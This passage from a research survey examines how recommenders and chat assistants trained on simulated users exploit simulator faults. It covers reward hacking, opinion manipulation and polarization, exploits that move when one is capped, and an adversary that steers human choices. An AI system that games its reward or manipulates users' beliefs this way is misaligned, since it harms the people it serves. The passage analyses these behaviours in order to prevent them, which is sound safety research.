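### Varying the system on purpose

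Companies can also extend this range by randomly assigning people to different systems. *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) used data from a Japanese advertising company that had randomly chosen which algorithm to run. Such an experiment records people's behavior and each algorithm's actual performance, so researchers can use data from one algorithm to predict how another will perform, then check the prediction against the other's results.

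*ConvApparel* (2026) proposes a similar check for simulated shoppers who talk to a recommendation assistant. When a bad assistant replaces a good one, the simulated shoppers should become more frustrated, less satisfied and more critical, as human shoppers do. A simulator that has only memorized how people talk to the good assistant would fail this check. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments varied the AI model and its methods, and they likewise support limits on belief change up to the strongest persuasion tested.

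A designer still has to extrapolate beyond the tested range. Suppose the video app randomly assigns people to feeds in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the videos are cliffhangers, and the 99th percentile of session length is 100, 110 or 130 minutes. The experiment directly supports a limit of 130 minutes for a policy that shows 20% cliffhangers. For a policy that shows 80%, extending the linear trend gives a limit of 250 minutes, but if the effect levels off after 20%, the right limit is still about 130 minutes.

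Testing a feed with 80% cliffhangers would subject people to the treatment that the designer is worried about. The music researchers note that a poor experimental policy can drive users away, and that a new user goes through onboarding only once. Williams and colleagues cite cost and possible ethical problems as reasons for not testing their manipulative assistants on people. Deliberate experiments can therefore justify limits for policies somewhat stronger than those already in use, but researchers have good reason not to test the most extreme ones. An optimizer may also find combinations of content that no experimenter thought to try.

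### Comparing with a random recommender

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty that compares changes in a person's preferences with those that would have occurred with random recommendations. They call these baseline changes natural preference shifts. Because the penalty uses this comparison, it does not need an absolute limit. Ideally, the comparison would be with a person who could see and consider all the available content, but no such data exist.

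They represent a person's preferences and each item as lists of numbers. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the person's engagement with the item. If *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ their preferences under the policy and *n*ₜ their natural preferences, the distance is

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ]

where E is the average over possible sessions. Suppose a user's engagement with a political video is 0.9, but would have been 0.3 after random recommendations. That step adds 0.6 to the distance. If the policy has simply found a video that the user would have liked just as much anyway, the step adds nothing. Because the formula covers only chosen items, it can miss some changes. If a policy puts someone off gardening videos and they never choose another one, the lost interest adds nothing to *D*.

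Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. They made users choose more predictably when their preferences fell in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting preferences there. They then trained a second user model on 7,500 ten-step records of these users' choices under a mixture of policies. The researchers specified how preferences lead to choices, but the model had to infer how preferences change.

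Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the original simulated users. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning reached a total engagement of 7.49 per session. The penalized version, which also gave weight to engagement under the users' initial and natural preferences, reached 5.28. This is a loss of about 30%, though the paper describes it as slight. But engagement with the chosen items under natural preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57, so the penalized recommender chose items that would have suited users even without its influence.

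A real company would have to train its recommender on the learned model and rely on the model's estimates. The next table compares these estimates with the true values for recommenders trained this way.

| Preferences used to measure engagement | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the policy produced | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
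| Initial | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Natural | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly. But subtracting the last row from the first gives a true distance of 8.23 for the unpenalized recommender, compared with an estimate of 5.01. For the penalized one, the true distance was 1.05 and the estimate was 1.37. The learned model made its larger error on the recommender that changed users more, as we would expect from the objection about logging policies. The test used a single simulated world, designed so that manipulation would benefit the recommender.

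A random recommender is also a questionable standard for what is natural. If most of the catalog is celebrity gossip, random recommendations will mostly be gossip, and a growing taste for it will count as natural. If a recommender helps someone discover jazz, the method may penalize it for a change the person welcomes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for an AI system to serve people whose preferences change, and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious.

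Because the 2022 method constrains the policy and not the user model, artifacts remain in the simulation, and some do not affect the comparison. For example, a fault that raises a user's interest in everything by the same amount at each step, whatever the recommender shows, raises both sets of preferences equally and cancels out of *D*.

### The right number of turns

Simulated users can also behave unrealistically even when a limit is numerically right. For example, language models can match people on conversation length while differing in most other ways. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria customer-service tasks to complete with an AI agent. They compared these conversations with ones in which GPT-4o played the customer. The human column gives the lowest and highest averages among nine groups defined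 by country, age and, in the United States, dialect.

| Measure | Simulated customers | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 16.2 | 14.3–16.3 |
| Words per customer turn | 13.4 | 11.2–14.8 |
| Customer turns with a question | 18.8% | 4.3%–14.5% |
| Customer turns with a polite phrase | 39.2% | 15.6%–24.0% |

The simulated customers were within the human range on both measures of length but outside it on questions and politeness. A cap on turns or words based on the human data would have had little effect on the simulation.

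Conversations with simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or following it only in part. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore focus on the agent's errors and neglect its trouble with confused customers.

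Success rates also differed. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Part of the first gap may be a selection effect, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row by bad luck, but the second gap is harder to explain that way.

Zhou and colleagues combined behavior, task success and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Comparisons between separate groups of people scored 92.7 on average, which is a useful reference for how much two samples of real people differ. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Many of the simulators are now old models, but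 Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

Simulated conversations can also be unrealistic when the researcher fixes their length in advance. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 wrote the next 30 turns of a real meeting. The simulated participants covered several topics and wrapped up the meeting, whereas people often need many turns to make progress. Differences from human behavior can even raise quality scores. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language-model judge gave simulated users an average of 0.851 and a human reference set 0.772, partly because the scoring favored longer conversations with more follow-up questions.

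Correcting one visible feature does not reliably improve the rest. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use polite phrases sparingly, the agent's success rates with them moved closer to its rates with Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American English, but further from its rates with Nigerian participants and speakers of standard American English. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings about how simulated customers differ from people, and tested it on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

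## Why an optimized policy moves to the limit

A plausibility limit determines which reactions a simulated user can have, and the reward determines which of those a trained policy will bring about. If stronger reactions receive more reward, the best policy will produce the strongest one the limit allows.

### The argument

Let *a* be how far the policy pushes the user, for instance toward a belief or a longer session, and let *J*(*a*) be the highest total reward the policy can earn with that push. The limit requires *a* ≤ δ. If *J*(*a*) keeps increasing as *a* goes from 0 to δ, the best permitted push is δ.

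This conclusion holds only if the reward is still rising at the limit, the policy can control the push, and training comes close to the best policy. It does not depend on whether the reaction is a simulator artifact or a genuine susceptibility.

A limit of this kind is binding, which means that relaxing it would raise the best reward. Economists call the extra reward per unit of relaxation the limit's shadow price. For the invented user introduced earlier, whose opinion starts at 0.5 and who sees 50 items, the best total under a per-step cap of δ is

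*V*(δ) = 49.75 − 0.125/δ

whenever 0.5 is a whole multiple of δ and δ is between 0.01 and 0.40. Raising the cap from 0.05 to 0.06 adds about 0.41 to the total, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 adds only 0.03. Above 0.40 the cap stops binding, because even the faulty item never moves the opinion further than that.

In textbook problems, relaxing a limit can never lower the best reward, since every earlier option is still available. A limit on a user model is different because it restricts the user's reactions rather than the policy's choices. A looser cap may also let the user lose interest faster after a bad item, which may lower the best reward if the policy can't avoid bad items.

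### Full strength at every step

Over a session, the policy chooses a push at every step and could in principle vary its strength. Control theory gives conditions under which it shouldn't. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a system whose state *s* changes at the rate *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a*, where the controller picks an action *a* between −1 and 1. The controller maximizes a reward for the state minus a cost *c*(*a*) for the action, added up over time. By a result known as Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximizes

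*p*·*g*(*s*)·*a* − *c*(*a*)

where *p* is what a small change in the state is worth over the rest of the session.

If there is no penalty on actions, this expression is a straight line in *a*, so its highest point is at one end of the range. The best controller then switches between −1 and 1, which engineers call bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds a third option, doing nothing. If the penalty grows with the square of the action, the best action is generally an intermediate value.

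For a simulated opinion *x* that yields a reward of *x* per step, the control is the change in *x* that the chosen item produces, between −δ and δ. A unit of opinion gained at time *t* adds one unit of reward per step until the session ends at *T*, so its value is *p* = *T* − *t*. Because *p* is positive until the session ends, the policy raises *x* by δ at every step until *x* reaches its maximum.

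Suppose instead that pushing annoys the user and reduces the reward by 2,000·*a*². The best push is then (*T* − *t*)/4,000. In a 50-step session, the push starts at 0.0125 and shrinks to zero, and the opinion rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. A cap of 0.05 would have no effect on this policy.

The principle also doesn't always determine the best action. When *p*·*g*(*s*) stays at zero for a while and actions carry no penalty, every action satisfies the condition equally well, and the best one may be moderate. This can happen if the reward is highest at some middling opinion, because once the opinion is there, the policy does best not to move it.

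Seyde and colleagues also trained controllers for simulated robots with four learning algorithms. Controllers free to choose any action tended toward the extremes, and penalties on actions reduced this tendency. On most tasks, controllers restricted to the two extreme values performed about as well as the unrestricted ones. The experiments show that reinforcement learning finds policies that favor extreme actions, though in tasks with little in common with recommendation.

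In *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024) study a controller that strengthens or weakens the links between simulated people to bring everyone to a target opinion. Each control can take any value from −*M* to *M*. The penalty on a control grows with its square, which would usually favor moderate values. But the speed at which a link changes also grows with the square of the control, and the best controls turn out to be −*M*, 0 or *M*. The numerical search converged on these three values even though it allowed intermediate ones. Opinions still gathered at a target inside the range of possible opinions, so a policy can push at full strength without driving anyone to an extreme view.

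### The invented user over 50 items

As before, the reward for each item equals the user's current opinion. That opinion then rises by 0.02 after an ordinary item and by 0.40 after a faulty one. With the cap, the rise after a faulty item is 0.05.

| Items shown | Items needed to reach an opinion of 1 | Total reward | Advantage over ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without the cap | 25 | 43.50 | – |
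| Faulty, without the cap | 2 | 49.40 | 5.90 |
| Faulty, with the cap | 10 | 47.25 | 3.75 |

Without the cap, the first faulty item earns 0.5, the second earns 0.9, and the remaining 48 earn 1 each. With the cap, the first ten earn 7.25 in total and the other 40 earn 1 each. The cap removes 2.15 of the fault's advantage of 5.90, a little over a third, but the best policy still begins with ten faulty items.

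The opinion ends at 1 in every row, even with only ordinary items, so a designer who looked only at final opinions could not tell whether the policy had used the fault.

The cap removes a larger share of the faulty items' advantage in short sessions. Over ten items, the total is 5.90 for ordinary items, 9.40 for faulty items without the cap and 7.25 for faulty items with it, so the cap removes 61% of the advantage. This share falls as sessions get longer and stays at 36% from 25 items on, because by then the opinion has reached 1 whichever items the policy chose.

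A cap of 0.02 would remove the advantage entirely, but only because every realistic item in the example moves the opinion by exactly 0.02. If a few excellent articles did move readers by 0.05, a cap of 0.02 would reduce their effect too. A cap of 0.05 would preserve it, and the policy could then score 47.25 with those articles, so the faulty item would offer no advantage.

### Displacement

The cap on step size turned two large steps into ten small ones. This is displacement, in which an exploit moves from a limited quantity, here the size of the steps, to an unlimited one, here their number.

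When session length is limited, a policy can exploit the number of sessions instead. Suppose a fault keeps a simulated viewer watching for 100 minutes, after which the viewer doesn't come back until the next day. The designer then caps sessions at 30 minutes. If the user model also makes people return sooner after an enjoyable session, as KuaiSim's does, a policy that brings the viewer back for three sessions a day recovers 90 of the 100 minutes.

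An exploit can also move from one belief to another. For example, suppose an assistant sells a food supplement to a simulated customer, whose probability of buying is their belief that the supplement works multiplied by their trust in the assistant. Both start at 0.5, and each of the assistant's ten messages can raise either the belief by 0.05 or the trust by 0.02. Without a limit, the best plan is to use all ten messages to raise the belief to 1 while trust stays at 0.5, which gives a purchase probability of 50%.

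Now the designer limits the belief to 0.6. The best plan uses two messages on the belief and eight on trust, and the purchase probability is 0.6 × 0.66, or about 40%. The limit lowers the reward, but it also causes a rise in trust that the unrestricted policy would not have produced.

### Theorems about what an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. Every attribute draws on a shared resource and has a lowest possible value. They prove that if the system's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective.

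Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The user's limited attention is part of the shared resource. Whichever two attributes the objective included, total utility eventually fell below its starting level. For losses of unlimited size, the theorem also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

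The two researchers also show that the problem disappears if the system keeps all omitted attributes at their starting values, because any gain in its objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown. Designing plausibility limits is hard for a similar reason, since the limits must cover reactions that nobody has thought of yet.

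*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the idea to agents that divide a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. Wang and Huang assume that the agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designer wants. They prove that the agent never puts more effort than the designer would like into the aspects the evaluation leaves out, and generally puts in less. The agent may abandon an aspect completely if the first bit of effort on it isn't valuable enough.

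Wang and Huang compare repeated fixes to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each repair leads to gaming somewhere else. They offer this as an observation, but their formula implies a version of it. In an example with three equally important aspects, quality is the square root of effort, and the agent gives an unevaluated aspect half the weight of an evaluated one. If the designer evaluates only the first aspect, the agent spends two-thirds of its effort on it and one-sixth on each of the others. If the designer also evaluates the second, overall quality improves slightly, but the third aspect's share of effort falls from one-sixth to one-ninth.

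Both theorems concern what a reward leaves out, whereas a plausibility limit restricts the simulated user. They apply to such limits only when the reactions a designer limits compete with the others for something scarce, like the assistant's ten messages in the supplement example. If the policy can exploit two faults without a trade-off, it will already be exploiting both before the designer limits one, so the limit won't make it exploit the other more.

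### Goodhart's law and the edge of the possible

Goodhart's law is often summarized as the idea that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the possible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Total reward is a linear function on this solid, so some corner always has the highest reward.

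Suppose the system optimizes a proxy reward that differs from the true reward, but not so much that the two point in opposing directions. Starting from the interior of the solid, a step in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow it. The proxy reward still rises along the face, but the true reward may fall.

For simulated users, the proxy is the reward they give, and the true reward is the one real people would give. The same pattern appeared in LOGIGEN, where the customer-service agent's score with a second simulated customer rose for several hundred training steps and then fell.

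Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation on 30,400 combinations of small artificial worlds, rewards and settings, none of which contained simulated people. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Stopping training early always prevented this decline, given a correct bound on how far the proxy could differ from the true reward. However, it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

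The faces of this solid mark what a policy can do in a given world. A plausibility limit is a constraint on the user model, so adding one changes the world and therefore the shape of the solid. A corner is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and such a policy may well keep a user's opinion in the middle of the scale. The result explains why strong optimization can start well and then become harmful, but it doesn't imply that simulated users will end up at their caps.

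Even a slight error in the reward can have a large effect if the policy can exploit it at every step. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay in an intermediate state that is useful only on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy rewards the intermediate state even slightly, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there. Similarly, a cap that makes an artifact look negligible at each step may still let it add up to a large effect over a session.

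### Where the argument fails

The reward may peak before the limit. Evans and Kasirzadeh's polarizing recommender is probably an example. Their main text caps click probabilities at 0.75, though their appendix gives 1.0. The recommender spent about the first quarter of each 30-step session finding out which way the reader leaned, which left about 22 steps. If it then showed the strong-left reader *n* right-wing articles, followed by left-wing ones, the expected number of clicks would be

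0.1·*n* + (22 − *n*)·0.4·1.055ⁿ

This is highest at *n* = 7, when the reader's probability of clicking on a left-wing article has risen to 0.58. An eighth right-wing article would lose more clicks than it gained. Seven articles also fit the length of the polarizing phase the researchers observed. On this calculation, the recommender stopped polarizing the reader because the session was nearing its end, well before it reached either version of the cap. In a session twice as long, polarizing the reader to 0.75 would gain more clicks than it lost.

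A recommender's objective can also include terms that stop the policy before it reaches the limit. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reward a recommender for matching users' opinions and penalize it for polarization and for moving opinions far from where they would otherwise be. With suitable weights, opinions remain stable, but if the reward for engagement is too high, the system can become unstable. Their follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a condition under which the problem has a single best resting point. A limit looser than that point would not determine where opinions settle. Both results are mathematical and concern the recommender's objective, so they don't make the simulated users more realistic.

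Pushing may also drive users away. Suppose each faulty item makes the invented user quit for good with a small probability, and ordinary items never do. The best plan shows any faulty items first and then continues with ordinary ones. The table lists the number of faulty items in that plan and its expected total reward.

| Chance of quitting after each faulty item | Best plan without the cap | Best plan with the cap of 0.05 |
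|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 faulty items, 49.40 | 10 faulty items, 47.25 |
| 1% | 1 faulty item, 48.71 | 4 faulty items, 44.15 |
| 2% | 1 faulty item, 48.23 | No faulty items, 43.50 |

At 2%, neither the cap nor the risk of quitting would remove the exploit on its own, but together they do. Without the cap, the policy takes the risk once and gains 0.40, but with the cap it gains only 0.05 each time, which is not worth the chance of losing the user. A per-step cap may therefore work much better in a user model with realistic quitting than in one whose users always stay to the end.

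In other cases the limit excludes the faulty response altogether. For example, a policy trained on sessions of at most 50 steps will never encounter a programming error that sets a simulated user's satisfaction to its maximum after step 60.

Finally, the policy may be unable to reach the limit. For example, the SlateQ recommenders had too little choice of documents to approach the session lengths that the refunds allowed.

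### Removed, reduced or relocated

A limit can therefore have three effects on an exploit. It removes the exploit if the best policy no longer gains from the faulty reaction, as when a 0.05 cap and a 2% risk of quitting are used together. It reduces the exploit if the policy still uses the fault but gains less from it. It relocates the exploit if the policy now earns the reward through a different reaction, such as trust in the seller.

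These effects can occur together, and total reward does not distinguish between them. The cap alone lowered the invented user's total but raised the number of useful faulty items. In the supplement example, the purchase probability fell by ten percentage points. Whether that was a partial success depends on whether real customers would come to trust the assistant as easily as the simulated one did.

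### When the edge is human

If a limit accurately reflects what people can do, a policy that operates at the limit may have found a real susceptibility. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested such a policy on people. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to make people prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game.

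Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary against a user model, a neural network fitted to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. In simulation, the adversary got the model to choose the target square 76.4% of the time. It then got 157 new human participants to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. About three-quarters of the simulated gain over 50% therefore carried over to people. The rest may be an artifact or may reflect differences between the two groups of participants.

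The adversary stayed within its budget and influenced the player through the timing of rewards. It tended to assign the target square's rewards when the player was likely to choose that square, and the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. The budget applied to the adversary's actions, so the experiment did not test a limit on the user model. But it does show that a policy can stay within a strict numerical limit while exploiting a real effect of something the limit doesn't restrict, such as timing.

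Limiting each reaction to a realistic size doesn't guarantee that a series of reactions is realistic. Some people may well change their opinion by 0.05 after one article, but possibly nobody would do so ten times in a row.

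## Experiments with limits in trained recommenders and assistants

Few researchers have trained the same policy with and without a limit and compared the results. Two teams working with large Chinese platforms came closest, one at the shopping site Taobao and the other at the ride-hailing company DidiChuxing (Didi). Most of their restrictions acted on the policy or the training data rather than on the simulated users' reactions, so their experiments test plausibility limits only indirectly.

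### A penalty on unusual actions at Taobao

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained Taobao's search engine on simulated shoppers. They first ran a random ranking policy on part of the real site and collected about 400 million records. They then trained a user model to imitate the real shoppers, while a second program tried to tell simulated interactions from real ones. After each page of results, a simulated shopper buys something, turns the page or leaves. The search engine earns a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. Its action is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks the products.

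The team noticed that the simulator matched the real site better when the new policy resembled the one behind the records. A powerful training method could therefore do well in simulation and badly on the real site. They wanted a remedy that would work even if a company could not reconstruct its old policy, so they used the size of an action as a stand-in for its unfamiliarity, because most past actions were small. If ‖*a*‖ is the size of the action and *r* the original reward, the policy receives

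*r*′ = *r* / (1 + ρ·max(‖*a*‖ − μ, 0))

Here μ is the action size above which the penalty applies, and ρ is the penalty's strength. Shi and colleagues set ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. With these values, an action of size 0.51 lowers the reward for a purchase from 1 to 0.67, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a purchase by more than half. An action of size 1.01 has to more than double that chance. The penalty is a soft limit on the search engine and does not change how the simulated shoppers react to an unusual ranking.

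The team then compared two policies on the real site, both trained with the same algorithm but only one with the penalty. The penalized policy always sold more items and had a higher total sales value, though the paper shows the size of the advantage only in a chart. In separate live comparisons, the policy trained in the simulator led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, against 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies fitted directly to the records.

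The comparison with and without the penalty is valuable because it used real customers and changed only the penalty. It supports keeping a policy near familiar actions, but it doesn't show that the unpenalized policy had found an exploit, since ordinary prediction errors also grow when a policy moves away from the data. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the penalized policy went above μ, or how much reward it gave up when it did.

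### Simulated drivers who worked more for less

In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) trained a policy that offers each Didi driver a daily task and a bonus for completing it. The policy earns reward for the orders drivers complete, minus the cost of the bonuses. The team built 15 neural-network simulators of drivers from company records, varying the random seed and the cities that supplied the data. They used 12 for training and kept three for testing.

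To check the simulated drivers' reactions, the team raised and lowered the bonuses in the records and used each simulator to predict how many orders the drivers would then complete. They sorted the responses into five groups, some of which were implausible. In one, drivers completed more orders when their bonuses fell, so a policy could cut bonuses and gain both the extra orders and the savings. The same implausible responses appeared in different simulators, and 15% of drivers fell into the same implausible group every time.

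The team took four measures against such errors. The first, a filter on the direction of the response, removed drivers from training if their predicted orders across all the simulators stayed flat or fell as the bonus rose. Of the four measures, this is the closest to a plausibility limit, because it excludes a reaction that the researchers believe people do not have. The filter is applied to drivers rather than finished sessions, so a policy can't learn to avoid it by changing its offers. However, it doesn't limit the size of the response, so a simulated driver who doubled their work for a tiny bonus would pass.

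The second filter kept each offer within the range the driver had received over the previous 14 days. If the policy went outside this range, the simulated session ended and the policy received a penalty of ten times the lowest possible daily reward. On its own, this restriction would still let a policy give every driver with a reversed response their lowest recent offer.

The other two measures came from earlier work on simulated robots. The first was an uncertainty penalty, which reduced the reward when the simulators disagreed. For each offer, the team subtracted 0.01 times the mean distance between the simulators' predictions and their average. If every simulator predicts that a driver will complete two more orders for less money, the penalty is zero. The second was to start each training run on a randomly chosen day in the records and end it after five simulated days, although the full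 task covered 30. Short runs give small errors less time to build up, but they don't help when a predicted reaction is wrong on the first day.

The table shows how orders and costs changed in simulation, relative to the policy that produced the records. The held-out figures come from one of the three simulators reserved for testing.

| Version of the method | Orders, training | Orders, held-out | Costs, training | Costs, held-out |
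|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four measures | +1.6% | +2.0% | +4.5% | +0.9% |
| No uncertainty penalty or short runs | +2.3% | +1.3% | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| No filters | +8.2% | +8.1% | −11.1% | −10.0% |

Without the filters, the policy seemed to increase drivers' orders by 8.2% while spending 11.1% less on them. With the filters, orders rose by only 1.6% and costs rose by 4.5%. The filters were evidently binding, since removing them changed the best policy. The researchers attribute the gain that disappeared with filtering to drivers with reversed responses, and their test of the simulators makes this convincing. But they removed both filters together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

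Testing in the held-out simulator did not reveal the problem, because it predicted 8.1% more orders, almost exactly what the training simulators had predicted. It was more useful for detecting the errors that the uncertainty penalty and short runs target. Without those two measures, the policy's gain in orders fell from 2.3% in training to 1.3% in the held-out simulator, as would be expected if the policy had exploited quirks of the training simulators. But the same policy also saved more money in the held-out simulator than in training, so this evidence is mixed. The evidence is clearer for a policy trained without any allowance for simulator error, which earned a reward of 0.450 in one held-out simulator, 0.241 in another and 0.027 in the third.

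Chen and colleagues also ran a seven-day live test with real drivers. Average daily reward rose by 6.9% with their complete method, Sim2Rec, and by 0.1% with a comparison policy. The test compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the filters contributed. Sim2Rec infers each driver's habits from recent behavior and adapts its offers, while the comparison policy, trained on the same set of simulators, did not. This adaptation may explain the entire gain. To isolate the filters' effect, the team would also have had to deploy the unfiltered policy, which would have cut real drivers' bonuses based on a reaction the team believed to be false.

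### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

An earlier study, *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022), offers a likely explanation for the reversed responses. It examined a food-delivery platform that pays couriers an allowance in certain periods. The platform's staff tended to raise the allowance when couriers were scarce, so high allowances coincided with low supply in the records. A model fitted to these records in the usual way predicted that a larger allowance would reduce deliveries, so the best policy under that model would have been to cancel all allowances.

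The same study shows the mechanism with a controller meant to keep a ball at a height of 62.5. When the ball is at height *y*, the controller pushes it by about *a* = (62.5 − *y*)/15, which moves it, on average, to *y* + *a*. In the records, *y* is therefore close to 62.5 − 15*a*, so the next height is close to 62.5 − 14*a*. Both formulas for the next height fit the records, but they give different predictions if someone changes the push. One more unit of push raises the ball by one unit under the first formula and lowers it by 14 under the second.

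Training more models on the same kind of records doesn't solve this problem, because each can learn the same false relationship. Didi's records also came from offers that human experts had chosen, although the 2023 study doesn't attribute its reversed responses to this. Taobao's random rankings would have avoided the problem, since they didn't depend on what shoppers were likely to do.

Didi's simulators therefore agreed with one another even though they shared an error. Prior knowledge about how people respond to pay exposed the error because that knowledge did not come from the records. Language models that play customers can also share an error. In *MIMESIS*, a customer-service agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real people. With three leading language models as the customer, it completed between 82.4% and 84.4%, so all three simulated rates were about 20 percentage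 points too high.

The prior behind the direction filter could be wrong for some drivers. A driver who wants to earn a fixed amount each day might reach it sooner with a larger bonus and go home earlier. For such a driver, the reversed response is real, and a policy that cuts their pay to get more work exploits it. The filter would hide this from anyone testing the policy in simulation. It would also leave the policy with no training on these drivers, who would still receive its offers after launch.

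Given how the records arose, an error is more likely than a real response in 15% of drivers, but only an experiment that varies bonuses at random could show which it is. The food-delivery team collected such data for their own platform. The ordinary model failed to rank cases by how much an allowance would help, whereas a corrected model ranked them reasonably well. The team had trained the corrected model to give extra weight to records that a different policy could use to expose the model's errors, which repairs the simulated response without removing the people who show it. In live tests in six cities, a policy based on the corrected model improved the supply of couriers by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points over the human experts' policy.

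### Language-model customers under a fixed limit

Experiments with chat assistants have mostly varied who plays the user, without varying the limits on the user's behavior. The *LOGIGEN* experiment trained one agent with a predictable simulated customer (temperature 0.1) and another with a less predictable one (temperature 1.0). The second agent earned less reward in training but eventually overtook the first when both were tested with a different customer.

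Changing the temperature tested variety, not a plausibility limit. A higher temperature makes a simulated customer's replies less predictable, but it doesn't exclude replies that no person would give. The training setup also capped conversations at 50 turns, and the researchers did not vary that cap.

LOGIGEN rewarded the agent for making the right changes to database records, such as the correct booking or refund, so a customer's praise did not affect the reward. Any exploit had to rely on information the customer revealed. The researchers suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew out extra hints, but they give no examples, so this mechanism remains a guess. A database check is also a narrow measure of success, since Zhou and colleagues found that rule-based rewards in a similar benchmark had no relation to the quality people perceived.

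Suh and colleagues trained all their assistants under a limit of five user turns, which covers 91% of the conversations in their collection of real chats. Even with this realistic limit, training with a role-playing language model did not improve the assistants' performance with people.

Making the simulated users more realistic did help. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on a benchmark built from real conversations, where language models judged the replies. The next table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

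| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, with a real person's opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model, with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Using a larger model for role-play alone helped little. With varied personas, a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the figure from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning a model of that size on real messages raised it to 75.0%.

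*MIMESIS* trains a simulated user to show 13 kinds of behavior found in real conversations, such as withholding a preference, gradually changing the requirements or refusing to answer a clarifying question. This is nearly the opposite of a plausibility limit, because it adds missing human reactions instead of removing false ones. Agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine simulated users that neither group had met in training. This consistency is encouraging, but Didi's simulators were consistent too, and the nine test users were all programs.

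### How close policies came to a session cap

None of these experiments measured how often the trained policy acted at the limit. For Taobao, that would be the share of actions at or just above μ. For Didi, it would be the share of offers at the edge of a driver's recent range, and a cluster at the bottom of that range would suggest that the policy still gained from reversed responses. The researchers also did not vary a limit in steps to see whether the policy's behavior changed with it, or check whether the policy shifted to something the limit did not restrict.

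Some recommender experiments come closer because they report both session length and the fixed cap on it. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) introduced two test environments based on Kuaishou's video data. A session ends after 30 videos, or earlier if the policy repeats a category too soon. *DARLR* (2025) used the same rules in these environments and in two others, based on ratings of clothes and music. The table gives average session lengths for three policies from *DARLR*. The first mostly picks the item with the highest predicted reward, the second is the paper's own method, and the third was trained directly on the rewards used in the test.

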